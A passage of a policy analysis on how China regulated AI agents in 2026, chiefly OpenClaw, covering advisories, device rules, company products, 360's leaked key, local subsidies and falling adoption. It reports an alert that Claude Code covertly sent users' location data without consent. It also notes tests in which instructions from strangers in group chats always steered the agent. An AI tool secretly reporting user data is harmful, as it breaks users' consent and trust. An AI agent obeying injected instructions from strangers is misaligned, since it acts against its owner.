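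The alert alone wouldn't settle the case. The agency could argue that it used different but equally good protection, or that the advice it ignored had nothing to do with the attack. For example, if the attacker came in through the open Gateway, it would hardly matter that nobody had reviewed a skill's code. It is uncertain how much weight a Chinese court would give to a security notice with no legal force. A firm with good reasons to depart from the advice would therefore benefit from recording them at the time.

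Following every recommendation isn't a complete defence either. A perfectly isolated agent with full logs could still break the same law by processing passport numbers it had no need to see.

### Whether binding rules on agents followed

By December 2026 China had binding requirements for phones and similar devices sold with a preinstalled agent. It apparently had no general law on AI agents, and no rule that made the March advice binding on everyone running OpenClaw.

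The broadest policy came on 8 May, when the Cyberspace Administration, the MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency) published "implementation opinions" on agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) called them guidelines. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the opinions distinguish decisions that only a user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions an agent may make alone, and users keep the final say over all three.

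This made human approval much more prominent than it was in most of the March documents. But the passage on decisions doesn't classify deleting a file or paying a bill, so a company designing an agent would still have to work out which group each belongs to.

The opinions also set different levels of control. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where agents may operate, and can use official filing, testing and product recalls. Office work and everyday entertainment count as lower-risk, and there the opinions rely mostly on company self-assessment, platforms and industry rules. Much of what people did with OpenClaw would probably fall into the lower-risk category, even though an office agent with access to the payroll can do a lot of damage.

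Lawyers and analysts have described the result differently. Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, saw China's new measures on AI ethics, agents and human-like AI as a move towards detailed, operational rules. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) called the opinions "high-level". "High-level" suits them better, because many of the items ask officials to research or explore something and set no deadline.

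Several later documents were drafts or voluntary commitments:

- On 3 July the Cyberspace Administration reopened comments on a draft revision of the main regulation on internet information services. It would require official approval before anyone offers such a service in China. Wang Limei, a law professor quoted in CCTV News' *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026), said these services now include agents. The comment period ended on 2 August.
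- In July an industry association released a pact on protecting personal information in agents, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). Baidu was among the companies involved.
- From 29 July to 12 August TC260 took comments on another practice guide, this time on how agents interact, as Digital Policy Alert's *Network Security Standard Practice Guide on AI Agent Interaction Security Requirements* (2026) records.
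- On 4 November the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, Tencent, Alibaba and others released their voluntary pact. Caijing's *中国信通院、腾讯、蚂蚁、阿里、抖音等共同起草发布智能体发展自律公约* (2026) presents it as carrying out the opinions' call for self-regulation, and lists better security as one of its eight commitments.

Companies offering agents to the public may also have had to follow older AI rules. Xie, Ren and Zhou list several that have taken effect since 2022, on topics such as recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. These rules apply to particular kinds of service, so whether they cover an agent depends on what the agent does. In its 2026 legislative plan, the State Council, China's cabinet, called for faster work on AI legislation, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. This suggests the government considered the existing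 rules incomplete.

The MIIT's notice of 6 November went further, setting requirements for phones, tablets, wearables and similar devices with a preinstalled agent. According to National Business Daily's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026), such a device must pass checks on how well the agent works with it before it can get a network access permit. It also needs a fraud risk assessment. The maker must keep the device consistent with the version that received the permit, report major changes to the MIIT and have the device tested again.

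The notice has force because the MIIT already controls these permits. The ministry had begun approving such phones before the notice appeared. Yicai Global's *China Clears Four More AI Agent Smartphones for Network Access* (2026) reported that the first received approval in late August and four more on 29 September.

The notice also treats updates differently from the March advice. Xinhua's *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) reports that before offering an update to agents on devices already in use, a maker must draw up a plan, have experts assess it and seek comments. This could stop a bad update from reaching millions of phones, but it could also delay an urgent security fix unless the MIIT allows a faster route. By IMDA's count, OpenClaw's developers had released more than 100 updates by 27 April, and users had to decide when to install them.

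Someone who downloads OpenClaw to a laptop would still appear to be outside the notice, since nobody sold the laptop with the agent installed.

### The Claude Code alert

On 8 July the NVDB used the same channel to issue an alert alleging that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, sent out user data without consent. Chow (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* that the alert applied to versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196, released between April and late June. The NVDB told developers to uninstall or upgrade the software and advised them to tighten controls on outgoing access.

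Anthropic replied that users in China were not supposed to have Claude Code. The week before, it had confirmed that it had put hidden code in the program to track users' locations. It said it wanted to stop illicit distillation, the training of one model on another's output without permission. McCann (2026), in *China Calls Claude Code a Security Risk Amid Deepening Anthropic-Alibaba Dispute*, reported that Anthropic called the code an anti-abuse experiment and rejected the word "backdoor".

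The two sides agreed that hidden tracking code had existed. "Covert tracking" would be more accurate than "backdoor", which usually means a concealed way into a system, because the reported code sent information out. But Anthropic's point about unauthorised users doesn't resolve the complaint about consent. A developer who broke Anthropic's terms by using the program might still not have known that it was reporting their location.

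The alert was easier to act on than the March list because it named the affected versions. An administrator could check the installed version in a minute and know whether to do anything, while someone told to reduce OpenClaw's internet exposure first had to find out what was exposed. The alert also dealt with a problem users couldn't have fixed through careful configuration alone, since the developer had added the code deliberately.

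The NVDB's advice on Claude Code had no more legal force than its advice on OpenClaw. But a company that knew it was running one of the listed versions and did nothing would find it harder to claim later that it was unaware of a specific problem.

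## How private firms and consumers were affected

No ban on OpenClaw applied to private companies or to people using their own computers. For them, the March guidance was advice to be careful. In the same weeks, China's large technology companies released their own versions of the software, and several local governments offered to subsidise its use.

### What companies launched

Tencent, which owns WeChat, promoted three products. QClaw was for ordinary users, who could install it with one click and send it instructions from their phones through WeChat. WorkBuddy was for offices, and Marvis worked more closely with the computer's operating system. All three were built on OpenClaw, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯QClaw将停运，轰轰烈烈的全民养虾运动画上句号* (2026), a column about QClaw's later closure.

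By 16 March, the financial newspaper 中国证券报 (2026) had listed products or installation services from most of Tencent's rivals. Global Voices and Fortune named several more.

| Company | Product | What it offered |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | JVS Claw | OpenClaw on a phone |
| Alibaba | Wukong | A platform connecting several agents for business tasks |
| ByteDance | ArkClaw | A cloud version that works with Feishu |
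| Baidu | Its own "lobster" | Products or installation services |
| MiniMax | MaxClaw | An agent launched in late February |
| Moonshot | Kimi Claw | An agent from the developer of the Kimi models |
| 360 | Security Claw | One-click installation from a security company |

The warnings don't seem to have slowed the promotion much. Tencent began testing QClaw on 9 March, the day before CNCERT's alert, according to DoNews' *QClaw 停运* (2026). On 21 March, ten days after the NVDB published its list, Tencent held another event in Shenzhen to help people install OpenClaw. The Wire China published a picture of the event.

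A 凤凰网 column says, without giving a source, that QClaw gained several million users in its first week of testing. Even a tenth of that number would matter for the official statistics, because the March exposure scans would have missed nearly all copies of QClaw, since it ran on people's own computers. These users also needed the advice on permissions and skills more than the advice on closing ports.

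One-click products also moved some decisions from the user to the company. Tencent chose the network address and where to store the API key for anyone who installed QClaw. It also opened its own skill store, SkillHub, which could protect beginners from the malicious skills on ClawHub, but only if Tencent checks the skills it accepts.

### What Alibaba Cloud told its customers

Alibaba Cloud's help page gives customers more practical instructions than CNCERT or the NVDB did. It is undated, but it mentions OpenClaw version 2026.3.2, so Alibaba Cloud probably wrote or revised it in March or later. It doesn't cite the official guidance, though most of its advice is the same.

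| Official advice | Alibaba Cloud's instruction |
|---|---|
| Keep the Gateway off the public internet | Turn off public access with one click on a basic server, or accept connections only from listed addresses |
| Check identities | List the user IDs that may send the agent direct messages |
| Apply least privilege | Disable tools that run commands, control the browser or fetch web pages, unless the work needs them |
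| Vet skills | Be suspicious of any skill that asks you to paste in commands or encoded text |
| Protect keys | Create a sub-account that can only call the model, and replace keys regularly |

The first of these is easy for a beginner. The second and third require editing a configuration file, and a misplaced comma can stop OpenClaw from starting. The list of user IDs covers only direct messages, so it wouldn't block instructions from strangers in a group chat. Such instructions worked every time in the tests by Zhao and colleagues.

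Alibaba Cloud reports that new installations of OpenClaw have high-risk tools turned off by default from version 2026.3.2. This protects people who never read any guidance. But an agent that can only exchange messages can't tidy a folder or check a camera, so many owners will turn the tools on. OpenClaw could then run commands without their approval, which was still the default in May.

The page also claims that OpenClaw has used a random port since version 2026.2.9. The official documentation gives the port as 18789, so the claim may apply only to Alibaba Cloud's ready-made copies. A random port hides an exposed instance from simple scans, but not from an attacker who tries every port.

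### 360's leaked key

The security company 360 announced Security Claw on 10 March. Its founder, Zhou Hongyi, promised it would "never leak passwords", according to Neowin's *China's biggest cybersecurity firm accidentally leaked an SSL key*. The next day 360 published a guide to deploying OpenClaw safely and warned that running it required caution. The source for the guide, lil business blog, is weak.

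On 16 March the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik found a private key in the Security Claw installer, where anyone who unpacked the file could read it. A website proves its identity with a certificate and a matching private key, which is meant to stay secret. This key matched a certificate covering every address ending in myclaw.360.cn. DomainTools' *Exposure of TLS Private Key for Myclaw 360* confirmed that the key was genuine and that the certificate was valid from 12 March 2026 to 12 April 2027.

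Anyone with the key could have set up a fake server that a browser would accept as 360's. To use it against someone, an attacker would also have had to redirect the victim's connection, for instance by running the Wi-Fi in a café.

360 told Sina Technology that it had included the certificate in the installer by mistake and that the leak would not substantively harm users. GMT8 Press reported that, according to 360, the certificate was used only for communication between programs on the user's own computer. Coinlive added that the web address pointed to 127.0.0.1, the computer itself, and that 360 had had the certificate revoked.

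If that is right, the leak was much less dangerous than it first looked. OECD's *Chinese AI Security Firm Leaks SSL Private Key in OpenClaw-Based Product* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, says the error enabled attackers to intercept and manipulate communications. In principle, if Security Claw looked up the address over the network, whoever ran the café's Wi-Fi could have answered with their own server's address. But the attacker would have had to be nearby and act before the revocation took effect.

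The explanation that this was a packaging mistake is less convincing. A program that accepts encrypted connections on the user's computer needs a private key, so the installer has to contain one or create one. The safe method is to create a different key on each computer, but 360 had apparently planned to use one certificate for all users. If so, the design was at fault as well as the packaging.

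A careful beginner might well have chosen Security Claw because a security company made it. Downloading it from 360 would also have been in the spirit of the NVDB's first piece of advice. Customers could not have prevented the leak, because only 360 could fix it.

### Local subsidies

Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, published a draft policy, *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施*, to support OpenClaw and one-person companies on 7 March, a month after the NVDB's first warning. Under the draft, a company that bought or built an OpenClaw system could get back up to 40% of the cost, with a limit of 2 million yuan (about $290,000) a year. Contributors of important code or of skills for local industries could also receive up to 2 million yuan.

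The largest sum in Longgang's draft, 10 million yuan, would be an equity investment, so the government's fund would own part of the company. Some reports described it as a grant.

Wuxi, Changshu and Hefei followed within days with drafts, which Xinhua summarised. Shenzhen Daily's *Longhua unveils draft policy to accelerate AI agent industry* (2026) covered a draft from Longhua, another Shenzhen district.

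| Place | Date of draft | Support on offer | Security terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longgang, Shenzhen | 7 March | Up to 2 million yuan in subsidies; up to 10 million in equity | None |
| Wuxi High-tech Zone | 9 March | Up to 5 million yuan for robotics and industrial inspection | Compatibility certification; least privilege on cloud platforms |
| Hefei High-tech Zone | 10 March | Up to 10 million yuan in computing vouchers, plus data and model vouchers | Not reported |
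| Longhua, Shenzhen | 10 March | Up to 20 million yuan for key projects | Not reported |
| Changshu | By mid-March | Up to 3 million yuan for platforms offering free installation | Support for a service that certifies skills |

Wuxi's draft came closest to the national guidance. Cloud platforms offering OpenClaw would have to enforce least privilege, block access to sensitive folders and hold regular security drills. Anyone deploying OpenClaw would also need certification that it worked with Chinese-made technology. Wuxi presented the certification as a way to reduce supply-chain risk, but a compatibility test wouldn't necessarily find a malicious skill.

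Longgang planned to subsidise "lobster service zones", where professional firms would install OpenClaw free of charge. At little cost, it could have required those firms to use an ordinary account and keep the Gateway on a local address. Even without such a rule, a free installation by an accountable company is probably safer than paying a stranger to do it.

The district also offered 30% off a "lobster box", a storage device with OpenClaw preinstalled. This partly fits the advice CNCERT and the Cyber Security Association gave two weeks later, to run OpenClaw on a dedicated device. But people keep their files on storage devices, so the box could put the agent on the same device as the family photos or company records that isolation is meant to protect.

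It is unclear whether any of these drafts took effect. The Standard's *Chinas Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies despite Beijings security concerns* reported that the comment period for Longgang's draft would close on 6 April. Longgang Media Convergence Group's *Longgang helps global AI developers launch at 'zero cost'* (2026) said the measures should take effect in 2026, but the published text leaves the starting date blank. Hefei had also only proposed its 15 measures, according to Jiemian's *Chinese cities race to attract AI startups amid OpenClaw boom*. The headline sums therefore show what local governments wanted to encourage, but not whether any company received money.

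### Installation, removal and unexpected bills

Guiyang Evening News reported that consumers could pay 500 yuan to have OpenClaw installed on a computer and 199 yuan to have it removed. 凤凰网 found people on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace, selling home installation and help with adjusting OpenClaw skills.

Paid installation changed who was using OpenClaw. Before version 2.0, installing it without help took an API key and a lot of command-line typing, as Huxiu's *龙虾之父，困在了龙虾里* (2026) describes. People who could do that could probably also check a port or set up a restricted account, but most customers of paid installers probably could not.

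Running costs were another surprise. A chatbot uses tokens when its user writes to it, but OpenClaw also has a "heartbeat", which wakes the agent at intervals to check for tasks. Each heartbeat can send a request to the model. If it ran every half hour and used 10,000 tokens each time, it would use 480,000 tokens a day even if the user sent no messages.

DoNews repeated media reports of a heavy user who consumed a million tokens in a day, and of someone who was billed nearly $20 after asking OpenClaw to collect the contents of one web page. Both stories are second-hand, and the cost depends heavily on the model. A prepaid account or a spending limit would have prevented either, but security advice wouldn't have, because nobody had attacked the agent.

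The Wire China wrote that a backlash from "lobster victims" prompted regulators to act. The backlash may have prompted some of the March warnings, but it could not have prompted the NVDB's first one, which came out before most of these people had installed OpenClaw.

### How one university passed the advice on

Shanghai Jian Qiao University adapted CNCERT's alert into a notice for its staff and students. It kept CNCERT's four risks and added four: exposure to the public internet, dishonest installers, the company supplying the language model, and high usage bills. The last risk rarely appears in the official documents.

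The university made the advice easier to understand, so students could follow it without knowing technical terms such as "Gateway". It compared hiring an unknown installer to paying someone to open your door and letting in a thief. It also warned against links that promised to "optimise OpenClaw" or provide advanced skills, and told people not to type passwords or private keys into the chat.

But the notice describes the dangers better than it addresses them, and it is less practical than the UCAS checklist. Its eight recommendations don't mention spending limits, although it warns of "sky-high" bills, and they give no specific advice on choosing an installer. It tells readers to use a container or virtual machine and to set up full logging, but doesn't explain how.

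The university advised against installing OpenClaw on a main work computer but didn't ban it. For a student with one laptop, the simplest way to follow the notice would have been not to install OpenClaw.

### Whether the mixed signals were deliberate

Observers have offered two explanations for why the warnings and subsidies appeared so close together. One is that the central and local governments had different jobs. In *China's OpenClaw push*, an analysis from the consultancy Sinolytics, Cheng (2026) described a "local sprint, central boundary", with districts competing to attract users while Beijing set the limits. China Policy's description of tacit central approval fits this explanation.

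Policy in China is often made this way, with local governments trying something and the central government later adopting what works. The national measures that followed fit this pattern. According to CFR, an American think tank, they encouraged the safe use of agents in 19 kinds of application, which suggests that the government wasn't trying to stop OpenClaw.

The other explanation is that regulators were struggling to keep up. Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, said that Chinese regulators usually respond to new technology with extraordinary speed but that agent adoption was "still outpacing them", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenClaw Frenzy Turns China Into Agentic AI’s Biggest Test Bed*. MLex also saw the warnings as an attempt to cool a frenzy that local governments had joined.

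The local drafts give some support to both. Wuxi's security terms appeared on 9 March, before CNCERT's alert, so at least one district was already combining promotion with precautions. Longgang also had that month to react to the NVDB's first warning, but its draft included no security terms. If the central government had planned a division of labour, it could easily have sent every district the same few conditions.

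Cheng pointed out that districts were starting to compete on the number of running agents and the amount of computing they used. This gives officials a reason to want more installations, even unsecured ones. Cheng also wrote that Shanghai had offered no incentives specific to OpenClaw, but Caixin Global reported that the city was promoting the software through a developer competition with prizes, so governments did not divide neatly into cautious and eager ones.

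Schaefer's explanation fits March better. Officials may well have been happy for districts to experiment, but there is no good evidence that they planned the combination, and much of the advice arrived after the public had started queuing. Both explanations can be true, since a government can approve of local experiments and still be surprised by how fast they spread.

### What happened to OpenClaw after March

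Adoption may have been outpacing regulators in March, but not for long. Nearly every available measure of interest in OpenClaw fell after the spring. The figures for GitHub and for npm, the registry from which many people download OpenClaw, come from Huxiu, and the Google search figures come from 快科技's *可能是史上最火的AI产品 OpenClaw小龙虾热度几乎归零* (2026).

| Measure | Spring | Later | Area covered |
|---|---|---|---|
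| WeChat's popularity index | Peaked in March | Falling until September | China |
| Google searches | Peaked in March | Near zero in July | Worldwide |
| Weekly npm downloads | Over 1.5 million in mid-March | Back to the level before the craze by the end of August | Worldwide |
| New GitHub stars | 5,900 a day in February and March | About 800 a week in late August | Worldwide |
| Visits to the GitHub page | About 28.8 million at the peak | Under 10 million in late August | Worldwide |

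Only the WeChat index is specific to China, and it measures attention, which usually falls after a craze even if people keep using the product. Google searches are a poor measure of Chinese interest because China blocks Google. The npm figure includes updates as well as new installations, so the summer pause in releases would have lowered it even if nobody had stopped using OpenClaw.

During the boom, Kalyani wrote in *Raising a Lobster* that China had passed the United States in total adoption. By September, the United States had more running copies than China, according to Capelouto (2026) in *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China*. This is roughly what one would expect if the Chinese warnings had put people off.

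But other causes could also explain the decline. Capelouto blamed the difficulty of using OpenClaw and the cost of tokens. 快科技 added that Chinese companies now sold more convenient agents. A person who switched from OpenClaw to WorkBuddy might disappear from a count of OpenClaw copies while giving an agent just as much access to their computer. 凤凰网 listed security among the reasons for the decline and thought users had become more careful about permissions, but it gave more weight to agents failing whenever a web page changed its layout and to users spending longer fixing an automated task than doing it by hand.

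Tencent's decision to close QClaw also looks mainly commercial. The company announced on 24 September that the service would end on 24 December, and offered to move users' data to WorkBuddy. Many people had stopped opening QClaw once the novelty wore off, and few wanted to pay for it. DoNews argued that free agents lose more money as people use them more, because every task uses tokens. Business customers are more likely to pay, and they have IT departments and legal duties that most consumers don't.

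CNCERT issued further advice on deploying and using OpenClaw on 17 April, according to Digital Policy Alert, so it evidently still saw a need for guidance after March. Even if people had lost interest in OpenClaw by then, they had not necessarily secured their copies. The best way to check would be to repeat the notification centre's March scan with the same method and see whether the number of exposed copies had fallen faster in China than elsewhere.

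Some of the danger could remain even if use falls. Someone who tried OpenClaw on a rented server in March and forgot about it may still be paying a few yuan a month for an outdated copy that is online and connected to their email.
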